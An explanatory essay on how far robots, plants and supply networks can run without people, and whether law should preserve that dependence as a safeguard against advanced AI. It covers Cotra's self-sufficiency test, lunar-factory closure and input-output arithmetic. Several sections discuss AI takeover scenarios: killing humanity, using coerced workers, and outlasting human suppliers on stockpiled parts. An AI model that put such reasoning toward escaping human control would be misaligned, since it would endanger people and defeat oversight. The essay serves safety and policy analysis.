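# Machine, plant or network: where limits on the self-sufficiency of robots should apply

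## What does it mean for a machine, a plant or a network to be self-sufficient?

An industrial system is self-sufficient if it can keep running, repairing and replacing everything it needs without human labour, physical or mental. No modern industry has reached this point. The idea has entered the debate about advanced AI because AI systems run on chips in data centres, and people still mine the raw materials for those chips, manufacture them, generate the electricity and repair what breaks. Some people see this dependence as a safeguard, because AI systems cannot do without humans while humans keep their machines running, and they suggest that law could preserve it. Such a law would have to specify whether it restricts a single robot, a plant or a network. A plant is one industrial site, such as a factory, mine, power station, chip factory (a "fab") or repair depot. A network is the set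 of plants, robot fleets and transport links that supply and repair one another, whoever owns them.

### A robot, a dark factory and a supply chain

The Walker S2, a humanoid robot that the Chinese company UBTECH introduced in 2025, changes its own battery. *China debuts world's first humanoid robot that changes its own batteries* (Ngo, 2025) describes a demonstration video in which the robot walks to a charging station, takes the spent battery out of its chest, puts it in a dock, fits a fresh one and goes back to work. UBTECH says the swap takes no more than three minutes and that the robot chooses between swapping and recharging according to the priority of its tasks. The company said in January 2026 that the Walker S2 is at most half as efficient as a person, according to *UBTech*, a commentary from MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

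Roboticists would still call the battery change autonomous. ISO's international standard *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks, based on current state and sensing, "without human intervention". This definition covers tasks but not who made the battery, keeps the dock powered or replaces a worn shoulder motor, so a robot can meet it while depending on people for every part in its body.

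A factory is usually called self-sufficient when nobody works on the shop floor. Engineers call such plants "lights-out" or "dark" because the machines need no lamps. *市场最前沿·工厂探“新”丨老牌机床制造企业的“黑灯”实践* (邹, 2026), a Xinhua report, describes one at a machine-tool maker in Shenyang, in north-eastern China. More than ten large machining centres run there around the clock, rail-guided carts bring them workpieces, and the finished parts move on through cleaning, storage and inspection. A night-shift inspector watches temperatures, spindle condition and power use on a screen in a monitoring room beside the hall. *超级工厂 转型有方* (杨, 王 and colleagues, 2026), also from Xinhua, reports that an ore-processing plant in the same province used to have nearly 80 staff in four shifts. Four or five now stand by for emergencies, and engineers start and control the whole process from a centre two kilometres away.

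Both plants have cut their direct human labour, the work that people do inside the plant. Total human labour also includes the human work that went into everything the plant receives, traced back through all suppliers. An ore mill that hardly anyone enters still gets its spare belts, sensors and electricity from places where many people work.

For a network, autonomy would mean that nobody works anywhere in the chain, including the quartz mine, the wafer plant, the fab, the power station and the depot that repairs the robots for all of them. No such network exists, though short loops have begun to appear. MERICS notes that Texas Instruments has bought UBTECH's Walker S2 robots for its semiconductor plants, while UBTECH uses Texas Instruments components in its robots. Robots would then be helping to make parts for robots, though people would still be working throughout the loop.

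### What Cotra means by self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, January 2026) is the best-known attempt to define self-sufficiency for a network. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, asks what would happen if every human suddenly died. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely without people, together with its chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry.

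The test depends on what people have built as well as on what an AI could do in principle. Suppose an AI system had the skill to run power stations, but people still built and maintained them. If those people vanished, the AI might not get enough robots into place before the grid failed. Cotra allows that the AI might improvise, but she treats the dependence on deployment as a merit of the definition. This dependence also makes the definition useful for law, because a legislature would find it hard to remove a skill from an AI system and much easier to regulate who maintains power stations.

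Cotra doubts that a gap between skill and deployment would last. She expects AI companies, fabs and their equipment suppliers to automate their own work as fast as they can. She is sceptical that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years, because the AI industry is not heavily regulated, favours new technology and can buy or build the parts of the supply chain that move too slowly. The first reason depends on current rules, which a statute written to keep people in the supply chain would change. Her argument gives little indication of how long such a statute could last.

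### Operating, repairing and growing

Cotra's test requires several abilities at once, and industry has some of them to a much greater degree than others. The most familiar is operating without people. In *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, Singh (2026) finds that the convincing cases are in high-volume work with little variety. For example, a machining cell that makes one part for weeks can run unattended through a night shift, with robot loaders, automatic gauging and monitoring of tool wear. But the arrangement is fragile, and a change in the product mix or one fixture that drifts out of tolerance is enough to disrupt it.

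Repairing without people is much rarer. An unattended plant needs a way to predict breakdowns, and the usual proposal is a "digital twin", a computer model that uses live data from the equipment to forecast wear and schedule repairs. Many of the installations in use, as Singh explains, are only dashboards. They show a fault but cannot act on the machine, so somebody has to be awake to read them. At Fabco-Air, a Florida maker of pneumatic parts, lathes run unattended all night and all weekend, but people still do the repairs. In the early years, according to Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023), a machine that stopped would telephone an employee, who got out of bed and came in to restart it. Operators now look at an app and decide whether the fault is worth the trip.

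Laboratory robots can do a little more. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes robots built from "Truss Links", motorised bars 28 centimetres long with magnets at both ends. In one experiment, a pyramid-shaped robot used a seventh bar as a walking stick and had to replace that bar after it notionally lost power. The robot latched on to a spare, let the old bar drop and roll down a slope, toppled over twice to get into position, picked up the spare and walked off in a little over six minutes. A person steered it from a keyboard throughout. The spare had been assembled from bought components, at a material cost of more than $200, and was lying on the ground. The robot had no means of making this part, but the paper's criteria permit that because they allow energy and ready-made modules to come from outside.

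Repair can also make a fleet durable when its individual robots are not. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a published debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, about how soon self-sufficient AI might arrive. Lee, the more doubtful of the two, imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week, and thinks nobody could sell it. But he grants that an AI that needed only about a thousand bodies could make do with robots that break down weekly, by continually repairing or replacing them. An inspector who examined only one of those robots would miss the durability of the fleet and its workshop.

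To grow without people, a system has to add capacity without them. At FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, robots build other robots, 50 in a 24-hour shift by one estimate repeated in Machine Design, and the factory can run untended for up to 30 days. This growth covers one step of production, lasts up to a month, and depends on people setting up the factory first. Cotra sketches a longer route for an AI population. The AIs might first compress their software so that more copies fit on the same chips. When they could compress it no further, they would need robots to mine high-purity quartz, make it into wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power sources.

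A law meant to keep a network dependent on people would have to apply before the network could grow, even though growth is the most dramatic of these abilities. A network that replaced every worn part but stayed the same size would not need people, yet it would fail Cotra's test because it would make no additional copies. Explaining how such a network could exist when none of its plants can manage alone requires arithmetic as much as robotics.

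### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

A sector stops needing people gradually. In another post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures this transition by how much output a sector would lose if all the people in it stopped work. Here *Y* is output with people and machines together, *M* is output with machines alone and *P* is output with people alone.

Adequacy, in Cotra's sense, is the first point at which *M* rises above zero, when machines can produce something without people, however slowly. Farming has not reached it. Yields would fall by well over 90 per cent without tractors and harvesters, but by 100 per cent without people, because the machines would sit idle. The two losses can add up to more than 100 per cent because people and machines make each other more productive. A farm would become adequate when its machines first brought in any crop by themselves.

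Parity comes when *M* exceeds *P*, meaning that taking away the machines would hurt more than taking away the people. Cotra's main example is AI research, where parity would mean that losing the AI systems would slow progress more than losing every human researcher. When she wrote the post, she thought AI research had probably not reached even adequacy, though she would not have been totally shocked to learn that it had.

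Supremacy is the point at which *M* exceeds *Y*, so that output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached this point, because a human partner does best by deferring to the engine on every move, and so adds nothing to its play but still costs money to support.

Cotra applies the same scale to what she calls AI production, which includes chips, fabs, fab equipment, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. Adequacy in AI production is the milestone to watch for whether machines still depend on people. Machines could become able to keep production going without people, though poorly, while people still accounted for nine tenths of the output, earned good wages and looked indispensable to any economist. The milestone might also pass unnoticed, because nobody would hand a sector over to machines as soon as they could barely run it, and so nobody would find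 out that they could.

### Why anyone would restrict it

A post by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes the plainest case for valuing human indispensability. It responds to a scenario from the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a conflict with a powerful AI ends with everybody on Earth falling dead in the same second. The post argues that both sides can lose a conflict. The AI would need electricity from a grid that people run and maintain. Its processors would last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the world's most complicated supply chains, with a few key firms at each step and much of the knowledge held in engineers' heads and passed on by apprenticeship. An AI that killed those people would destroy the system that sustains it. The argument assumes an AI with long-term goals, for which survival matters. AI Impacts concedes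 this, but adds that an AI without such goals would have less reason to seize control.

AI Impacts grants that a sufficiently capable AI might learn the work, but argues that it could not be confident of this without trying. Good robot hands would not be enough to give it that confidence, since most people have excellent hands and still need years to learn a trade. The AI would have to test itself by running a fab or maintaining its own grid, which people would notice far more easily than a hidden flaw in its intentions. On this view, the AI's dependence protects people both by giving it a reason to keep them alive and by making any attempt at escape visible.

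Some readers of the post *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" stands for transformative AI) were not persuaded. One argued that an AI able to kill everyone at once would surely have secured its independence first. Another suggested that it could keep a fraction of humanity at work, or that enough automated industry could sustain it for years while it learned to do the rest. A third worried about a much weaker system that does enormous damage without thinking ahead, and discovers only when it needs maintenance that nobody is left to provide it. This last case is the hardest for the post's argument, because dependence can deter only an AI that understands it is dependent.

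People disagree about how much of the work an AI could learn unaided. In his debate with Cotra, Lee says that if every semiconductor worker disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the world's fabs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on the workers' unwritten knowledge because it is profitable, and that later systems may learn well enough by trial and error. The ore plant in Liaoning lends her view some support, though a fab is a far harder case than an ore mill. The plant's chief ore-processing engineer told 杨 and colleagues that workers used to judge the grinding by eye, ear and touch, and that nobody with less than eight or ten years' experience could do it. Sensors and automatic controls now do most of this work.

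But if Cotra is right about the incentive, AI Impacts' reply is weaker, because it relies on the test being conspicuous. Firms that automate fabs and power stations for profit carry out the test themselves, one plant at a time, and publicize it, so an AI would not need to test in secret. A legal limit could help here by requiring somebody to approve what would otherwise be a routine investment.

Such a limit would not be a complete defence. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and stay in control while still relying on people for key physical tasks, and she warns against delaying other safety measures until self-sufficiency is close. In the debate with Lee, she says that once an AI needed only hundreds or thousands of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough. A law that kept one essential task for people (a "reserved step") would therefore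 protect very little if a few hundred specialists could perform it.

It would also have a disadvantage. Workers at the Shenyang plant used to load machines by hand and could watch one or two each; the head of the production line told 邹 that efficiency has since risen by 50 per cent. Wyder and colleagues think human engineers are unlikely to be able to maintain the growing number of robots in the long term. They want robots that can sustain themselves because people would no longer have to do the work, which is also why others fear such robots.

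### The legal choice

A legislature that wanted to keep people necessary could limit the self-sufficiency of individual machines and plants (a unit-level rule) or of whole networks (a system-level rule). Under a unit-level rule, regulators would assess each machine or plant by itself, so they could miss a group of plants that are not self-sufficient alone but supply everything the others lack. Under a system-level rule, they would assess what the plants can do together, but they might not recognise the group as a network if its plants have different owners, are in different countries and report to different authorities.

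## How can a network do without people when none of its plants can manage alone?

A factory that makes only gears cannot keep itself running, and neither can one that makes only motors, but each may supply what the other lacks. Engineers use the word closure for the share of what a productive system needs that it makes for itself. At full closure, nothing comes from outside except raw materials and energy. Closure depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A gear factory that buys its steel, motors and spare parts has a closure near zero. If the boundary also includes the steelworks, the motor factory and the repair depot, closure rises even though no machine has changed.

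The idea comes from research on self-copying machines, much of it meant for space, where every missing part has to come by rocket. Economists independently developed much the same arithmetic to study how industries supply one another. It can also be used to trace human labour through a network.

### Von Neumann's sea of parts

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann set out to show how a machine could build a copy of itself. Many people thought this was impossible. Some argued that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, since an assembly line can make cars but no number of cars can make an assembly line. Others argued that the machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

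Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, describe the two models von Neumann used to work out his answer. In the informal one, a machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts with its instructions on a memory tape. It picks up parts one at a time, throws back any the tape doesn't call for, and joins the rest together. When it has built a second body, it copies the tape into that body and switches it on. This avoids the endless descriptions because the machine follows the tape while building, then copies it mark by mark without interpreting it, so the tape need not describe itself.

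The other model replaces the sea with a checkerboard. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. Von Neumann could prove that a pattern of squares on this board can act as a general-purpose computer and build any machine that the board's parts allow, including itself.

This settled the logical question but left the industrial one open, because the sea supplies the machine's parts already finished. Copying becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough. The NASA team whose work Freitas and Gilbreath edited imagined a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into a second, otherwise complete robot. The magnetic-bar robot that replaced its own dead limb is a less extreme case, but it too relied on a finished part, a spare limb that people had assembled. To judge closure, we need to know how much of the sea the machine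 would have to make for itself.

### The NASA lunar factory

NASA's team tried to answer that question during the summer of 1980. One of its designs was a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed" and make 100 tons of its own components a year. The study's *Feasibility* section describes mining robots that would dig up soil, a chemical plant that would separate it into elements, and other machines that would cast and finish the parts. Assembly robots would fit the parts together, mobile robots would do the repairs, and a canopy of solar cells would power everything. None of these units could survive alone, because the mining robots cannot make wheels and the casting machines cannot dig.

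Freitas and Gilbreath define closure as the factory's ability to produce everything it consists of, and they divide the requirement into three parts. Matter closure means the system can process materials in every way needed to build itself. Energy closure means it can generate enough power in the right form. Sunlight may come from outside, but the factory has to make its own solar cells. Information closure means it can direct all of this work. The factory could make all its own parts and still lack information closure if people on Earth steered its robots by remote control.

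This last requirement matters most for the dependence of machines on people. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that industry on Earth, taken as a whole, already makes all the machines it uses to make machines. It has long had closure of parts, with people working at every stage. An engineer planning a lunar factory wants to know what must come from Earth, while a legislature that wants machines to go on needing people has to look at who does the work, including the mental work.

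A network that can make every kind of part must also make enough of them and make them fast enough, which the team treated as separate conditions. A network with one small bearing factory might be able to make all its parts and still run down because bearings wear out faster than the factory replaces them. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later paper on lunar factories, adds that full closure covers tools as well as parts, so the network must also make the bearing factory's grinding machines.

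Adding a machine to make a missing part can create a need for other parts. If a factory cannot make ball bearings, the designer can add a machine that does, but that machine has its own parts, some of which may need further machines. Freitas and Gilbreath give a test for whether this process ends. The list of parts stays finite if making each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part, and grows without end if it requires more than one. With an average of 0.5, 1,000 original parts lead to 500 more, then 250, and eventually to 2,000 in all. The team saw no reason in principle why a real factory should fail this test, but it did not know how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

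Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that particular applications could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure. The remaining 4 to 10 per cent would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are hard to make but light to carry. Like vitamins, these parts can be indispensable even in small amounts. The Tukey ratio, one measure the team discusses, divides the mass of outside supplies by the mass of everything the system needs to copy itself. By this measure, a robot factory that imports only its chips would look almost independent, although it would stop without them.

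The last few per cent also require the most processing. The team estimated that a factory could get more than 90 per cent of the material for each kilogram of new machinery from 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil. To get all of it, a factory that used the 84 elements found in American industry would have to process 2,984 kilograms, because some of those elements are very rare on the Moon. A factory designed to use only 18 elements would need 45 kilograms.

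While imports were cheap, nobody would close the last gap just to save money, so a network might stay dependent on people for a long time even if no law required it. But the difference between 2,984 and 45 comes from choosing a simpler design, and a network built for independence more than quality could make the same choice. A self-sufficient network may therefore need to contain less than the complexity of today's industry suggests.

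### A lunar industry that becomes independent in stages

The NASA team's seed would have been a single large factory, complete from the start. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) offer a cheaper route in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*. Their model, first published in 2013, begins with equipment too limited to copy itself. Each generation of equipment builds the next, and closure rises over six generations.

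The first set of machines weighs about 7.7 tonnes and includes five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. The second generation is worse. Its machines are made of crude alloys from lunar soil and need to be two and a half times as heavy. The paper compares the plan to starting with machines from the 1700s and working up to the present, with the advantage that people on Earth already know how to do it.

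| Generation | Electronics | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete machines come from Earth | People, mainly by remote control |
| 2 | Boxes of electronics come from Earth | People, by remote control |
| 3 | 90% made on the Moon, with imported chips | Remote control, with trials of autonomy |
| 4 | 95% made on the Moon; work starts on chip-making machines | Autonomy under close supervision |
| 5 | 99% made on the Moon, including chips | Autonomy under loose supervision |
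| 6 | 100% made on the Moon | Nearly full autonomy |

In the model, the industry reaches full closure after either 12 or 41 tonnes of equipment are landed on the Moon. With 12 tonnes, the machines work at half their maximum rate and the industry grows to 156 tonnes, with 60 humanoid robots. With 41 tonnes, the machines work at their maximum rate and the industry grows to as much as 40,000 tonnes, with up to 100,000 robots. Even in the sixth generation, when the industry makes all its electronics on the Moon, the robots have only "nearly" full autonomy. If people still had to make some of the decisions, the industry would have matter closure but would not be self-sufficient.

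Metzger and colleagues explain why the last 1 per cent would matter so much to a growing industry. Chips weigh very little, but an industry that grows exponentially needs exponentially more of them, and within a few decades the launches would cost too much. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) gives the simpler example of 80 per cent closure, at which a fifth of the mass of every new factory has to come from Earth, however many factories already exist. Partial closure therefore limits growth much more than it limits survival.

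The assessment is very rough, as its authors acknowledge. Its spreadsheet model leaves out the cost of developing the technology, and the results change greatly with the assumptions. If the robots take three times as long to assemble things, the mass to be landed rises to about 83 tonnes unless each generation gets more time. At the speed of the commercial 3D printers of the day, a generation might need ten years instead of two. The forecasts of robot intelligence are extrapolations by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The model is better evidence for the order of the steps by which an industry might become independent than for the date.

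Metzger and colleagues expect their industry to consist of specialised sites with transport between them, which is their most useful idea for the legal question. One laboratory might make all the chips on the Moon and send them to the places that build robots. They refuse to call the industry a "self-replicator" because that word suggests a complete set of equipment in one place that builds another complete set somewhere else. Businesses and industries on Earth don't work like that, and even animals, which do copy themselves, depend on other species in their ecology. Such an industry could reach full closure even if none of its plants could last a year alone.

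### What plants use up in supplying one another

To tell whether a group of specialised plants can supply all its own needs, one has to add up what each takes from the others. Economists do this with the input-output model, which they associate above all with Wassily Leontief. The model gives every product a row and a column in a table called *A*. The entry *a*ᵢⱼ is the amount of product *i* that goes into one unit of product *j*. If *x* lists the total output of every product, then *Ax* is what the plants use up in supplying one another, and *c* is what they have left over:

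*x* = *Ax* + *c*

With some tables, the network produces no surplus. Suppose that a unit of materials takes 2 units of parts, and a unit of parts takes 0.6 units of materials. Making one unit of parts then uses materials that took 1.2 units of parts to make. The two plants together use up more parts than they make, and making the plants larger will not help. Examining each plant separately does not reveal the problem, because neither uses any of its own product.

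The Hawkins-Simon condition rules out such cases. David Hawkins told Herbert Simon that, in economic terms, it means any group of industries must be able to meet at least the demands that its members make on one another. Hawkins published a mistaken version in 1948, Simon found a counterexample, and they published the correct result together in 1949. *David Hawkins and the making of the Hawkins-Simon conditions* (Parys, 2021) quotes from the letters in which they worked it out.

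The precise version uses the matrix *I* − *A*, where *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The top-left entry, the top-left two-by-two block, and so on up to the whole matrix must all have positive determinants. Giorgi (2023), in *Proofs of the Hawkins-Simon Conditions and Other Related Topics*, notes that there are more than 60 known equivalent conditions. One is that *I* − *A* has an inverse with no negative entries, and another is that the dominant root of *A*, its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. The eigenvalue condition resembles the NASA team's test for a finite parts list, because in both, each round of requirements has to be smaller, in the long run, than the one before.

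Giorgi also shows that if a network can produce some surplus of every product, it can produce any mix of surpluses, given enough capacity. A network that normally sells its surplus as consumer goods could therefore make spare robots or new plants instead.

The basic model treats everything as a steady flow and leaves out the machines and buildings that a growing industry must accumulate. Hawkins's 1948 paper and Leontief's later work add them through a second table, *B*, which lists the capital needed for each unit of extra output. A network that only has to maintain itself can do without this investment, as long as *A* includes the replacement of whatever wears out. If *A* omits those replacements, a network that is slowly wearing out will appear able to sustain itself.

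### Three plants and one staffed repair shop

People do not appear in *A*, so a network can satisfy the Hawkins-Simon condition and still need them everywhere. To include them, let *l* be the hours of direct human labour in each unit of output, and *v* the hours of total human labour. The total for each product is its direct labour plus the labour in its inputs, so *v* = *l* + *vA*. Solving for *v* gives:

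*v* = *l*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹

A hypothetical network of three plants illustrates the formula. One produces materials, one makes parts, and one repairs the machines in all three. Only the repair plant uses human labor, at half an hour per unit of repair. Each row below lists the inputs to one unit of output, so the table's rows are the columns of *A*.

| One unit of | Materials | Parts | Repair | Direct human labour | Total human labour |
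|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 hours | 0.12 hours |
| Parts | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 hours | 0.10 hours |
| Repair | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 hours | 0.54 hours |

The network passes the Hawkins-Simon test comfortably. The three determinants are 1, 0.96 and 0.885, and the dominant root of *A* is about 0.39. To deliver one unit of parts to a customer, the plants must produce a total of 1.11 units of parts, 0.46 of materials and 0.20 of repair. That repair takes 0.10 hours of human work, which is the total labour shown for parts.

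Nobody works in the materials plant, but each unit of its output requires about seven minutes of human labour. Six of those minutes come from the 0.2 units of repair that the plant uses directly to make each unit. The rest comes from repairs at the parts plant and from the materials and parts that the repair shop uses. If the repair workers left, the two unstaffed plants would stop once their machines broke down.

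If robots take over the repair shop and the amounts in *A* stay the same, the 0.5 becomes zero, and so do all three totals. The materials and parts plants no longer depend on people, even though nothing has changed on their own premises.

This can happen even if the robots are inefficient. They might break tools, fit parts badly and throw many away. In this example they could use up to about 5.2 units of parts for each unit of repair, seventeen times as many as before, and the network would still cover its own needs. At that limit, it would have very little left over for anyone else. Cotra points out that machines may become able to keep a sector going long before they do it well. Similarly, a network with a large margin in *A* can keep running even if the robots that replace its workers do the job badly.

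Governments already publish figures of this kind. Britain's Office for National Statistics estimates how many full-time jobs each unit of final use supports, and compares the direct effect on employment with the total effect. The figures are meant to help analysts judge how extra output affects employment, but the same method would also show the human work that an unstaffed factory depends on.

### Two opposite mistakes

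An inspector who looked only at the materials plant might wrongly conclude that it did not need people before the repair shop was automated, and that it did afterwards. Before the change, the plant had no staff, but people at the repair shop kept it running. Afterwards, the plant still could not mend its own machines, but the technicians it called in were robots from another site.

Both inspectors would have seen the same plant, which has no staff and needs 0.2 units of outside repair for every unit of materials. No examination of that plant alone could show which inspector had made which mistake. They would have to follow the repair contract to the repair shop and find out who works there, then do the same for the shop's suppliers.

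How far human work spreads through a network depends on the pattern of connections. If every plant relies on every other, directly or through suppliers, then all the entries of (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ are positive, as Giorgi notes, and a single human job anywhere adds some human labour to every product in the network. But if a furniture factory with a thousand workers buys parts from the three plants and sells them nothing, its workers contribute nothing to the plants' inputs. If those workers left, the plants would lose a customer but keep running. A count of jobs across all four sites would suggest strong dependence on people, although the three plants could run without them. Identifying such a self-sufficient group is much harder in real trade records than in a four-site example.

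Hours of human labour can also be a misleading measure of self-sufficiency. Suppose robots do 99 per cent of the work in the repair shop, and the rest is a delicate adjustment that only a person can make. Total human labour falls to a hundredth of what it was, about four seconds per unit of materials. But the network is no more self-sufficient than before, because repair stops without the adjustment, and production of materials and parts then stops too. A network is not self-sufficient if any essential task can be done only by people, however little time the task takes.

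Conversely, total labour can be positive even when the network could manage without anybody. The owner might employ people in the repair shop because they are cheaper than robots that could do the same work. The formula records only who does the work at present. To measure dependence, *l* should include only the hours of work that machines could not do, and *A* should include the extra parts and repairs needed by the machines that would do the rest. Employment records do not contain this information, because it depends on what machines can do.

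### A fleet that repairs itself

The same arithmetic applies to robots that repair one another. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet runs continuously, each robot fails after 500 hours of work on average, and another robot needs 20 hours to fix it. Repairs take up 20 hours in every 500, or about 4 per cent of the fleet's working time. If a broken robot also stands idle for the 20 hours, the fleet loses nearly another 4 per cent, which leaves about 92 per cent of its time for other work.

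The fleet can keep itself running with much less reliable robots than these. If every robot broke down weekly, like Timothy Lee's imaginary one, and each repair also took 20 hours, repairs would take up about 12 per cent of the fleet's working time.

The few failures that robots cannot fix matter more than frequent breakdowns. A robot that runs all year fails about 17.5 times. If robots cannot fix 2 per cent of these failures, a fleet of 10,000 would at first lose robots at a rate of about 3,500 a year. Without replacements, the losses would slow as the fleet shrank. About 30 per cent of the fleet would be gone after a year, half after about two years, and more than 80 per cent after five.

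| Failures beyond robot repair | Time for the fleet to halve |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | About 20 years |
| 1% | About 4 years |
| 2% | About 2 years |
| 5% | About 9 months |

People could prevent this decline with little work. If human technicians could fix each of the 3,500 hard cases in 20 hours, the repairs would take 70,000 hours a year, or about 40 full-time workers. Without those workers the fleet would slowly disappear, yet they are far fewer than the hundreds or thousands in Cotra's warning about coerced workers.

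New robots could also make up the losses if the fleet can build them. With 2 per cent of failures beyond repair, an average robot works for 25,000 hours before it is lost. Repairs over its lifetime take about 1,000 hours of other robots' time, so it contributes roughly 24,000 hours net. The fleet can maintain its size if building a replacement takes less than 24,000 hours of robot work, counting all the work in mines, fabs, power stations and transport as well as final assembly. This is the Hawkins-Simon condition for a network with one product, which requires that the fleet use up less than one robot in making a robot.

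A repair depot would fail a test of self-sufficiency because it builds no robots, and a robot factory would fail if people mined its metals. Testing either site alone could therefore give the wrong answer about whether the whole fleet can do without people. A fleet of flimsy robots that are quick to build may also outlast a fleet of sturdy ones that need rare materials and years of robot labour.

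### Running on stored parts

A network with gaps in its closure can still run without people for a while if it has a buffer stock of what it cannot make, such as parts, fuel or spare machines. The NASA team's designs include depots between the stages of production, so that assembly can continue when the parts plant fails, and the parts plant can continue when the supply of materials stops. *Feasibility* describes the depots as a way to handle ordinary breakdowns, but they would work equally well if a human supplier refused to deliver.

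In the fleet of 10,000, about 3,500 spare robots would cover the first year's losses. A fleet larger than it needs to be has the same kind of reserve. If 2,500 robots are enough for the essential work, a fleet of 10,000 can halve twice before it fails, which takes about four years. Its closure does not change during that time, and people built every robot in it.

A network that can't make several of the things it needs can run only until its first essential stock runs out. Each stock lasts for its quantity divided by its rate of use. A network with five years of chips but six months of lubricant would therefore stop after six months, unless it could slow down, take lubricant from idle machines or find a substitute. It is hard to judge from an inventory how long a network could last, because the inventory may omit an essential item and doesn't show how well the network could improvise.

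Relying on vitamin parts to keep a network dependent is a particular problem because the parts are easy to store. Chips, bearings and instruments are worth controlling because they are so hard to make, but they are also small and light. At 96 per cent closure, a copy of the 100-ton lunar factory would need 4 tons of vitamin parts. A supplier that delivered several years' needs in advance would give up most of its power to stop the factory.

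Stored parts also make short tests unreliable. A robot factory that runs untended for 30 days may be using up bearings, tools and coolant that people delivered the day before the test. It would then still depend on human labour done earlier and elsewhere. To rule this out, a test would have to outlast the stocks, or inspectors would have to measure the stocks and compare them with the rate of use.

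A network that grows uses up its stores sooner. A stock of chips that would last ten years at a constant rate of use would run out in the fourth year if use doubled annually. A network living on its stores would therefore do best to stay small and develop ways to make what it lacks. If it could make everything it needed before the stock ran out, its temporary independence could become permanent.

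## How much do today's robot fleets and supply chains still depend on people?

Ajeya Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to keep today's AI systems running. Her figure, from her debate with Lee, includes not only data-centre staff but also the people behind the chips, power stations and mines that AI depends on. Lee did not dispute it, though he disagrees with her about nearly everything to do with timing. The number could fall a long way before it reached zero, and factories where robots help to build robots are an obvious place to look for the first reductions.

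### The robot factories of 2026

UBTECH, the maker of the battery-swapping Walker S2, opened a humanoid factory in the southern Chinese city of Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. The company plans to make more than 10,000 robots a year there, at a design rate of one every ten minutes, and promotes the plant as robots making robots. 张 and 刘 (2026) report in *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台* that two of UBTECH's own models, the Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2, stack and unstack boxes, load and carry parts, and can cope when a box has shifted out of place. At the assembly stations, robot arms, power-assisted lifting arms, driverless carts and turntables bring the heavy parts into position.

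The humanoids fetch and carry, while simpler machines help with the assembly. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), from a news service that covers the Chinese car industry, describes the Cruzr robots working with human operators. A power-assisted arm also normally needs a person to guide the part while it takes the weight. Each robot needs more than 2,000 screws of over 50 types, so to finish one every ten minutes, the plant has to drive more than three screws a second. A tightening system supplies the screws, sets the torque and records the result, but neither account makes clear whether a person or a machine holds the driver.

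Neither account gives a headcount, but the planned output may reflect human working hours. At ten minutes each, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, or one eight-hour shift a day for about 210 days. Running nonstop all year at that pace, the line would produce more than 52,000. UBTECH may instead lack the orders or parts for that many.

*Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (曹, 2026) cites a company statement that every finished robot goes through more than four hours of tests, so at full speed about two dozen would be under test at any moment. At another Chinese plant, in Foshan, people do much of the work around this stage. The industry blog Xpert.Digital describes engineers who adjust the workstations, wire sensitive electronics by hand and clamp each finished robot into its test rig. A blog is weak evidence, but these jobs are plausibly hard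 to automate because they involve floppy cables and one-off adjustments.

Most of what goes into a Liuzhou robot must come from elsewhere. UBTECH's publicity names Siemens, which helped design the plant and its control software, but not the makers of the motors, gears or batteries. MERICS reports that the robots also use components from Texas Instruments. Shenzhen Government Online says the plant is near the assembly halls of Dongfeng, a carmaker and early user of UBTECH's robots, as part of a wider effort to locate suppliers and customers close together. Any assessment of how far robots make robots in Liuzhou would therefore have to include the neighbouring plants.

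XPENG, an electric-car maker, had started a production line for its own humanoid, IRON, four days earlier. According to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026), machines carry out more than 80 per cent of the line's core processes, and the first robot walked off it unaided. By late November the company was describing the line as fully automated, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026), and had postponed mass production from the end of 2026 to January 2027.

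The percentage of processes automated is a poor measure of hours of work saved, because the fifth that people still do may take most of the time. XPENG's chairman, He Xiaopeng, also told the audience at the November event that nearly 10,000 engineers and production staff from the car division were supporting the robot's development, as Gasgoo reports. Their work counts towards total human labour even if most of them never stand beside the line.

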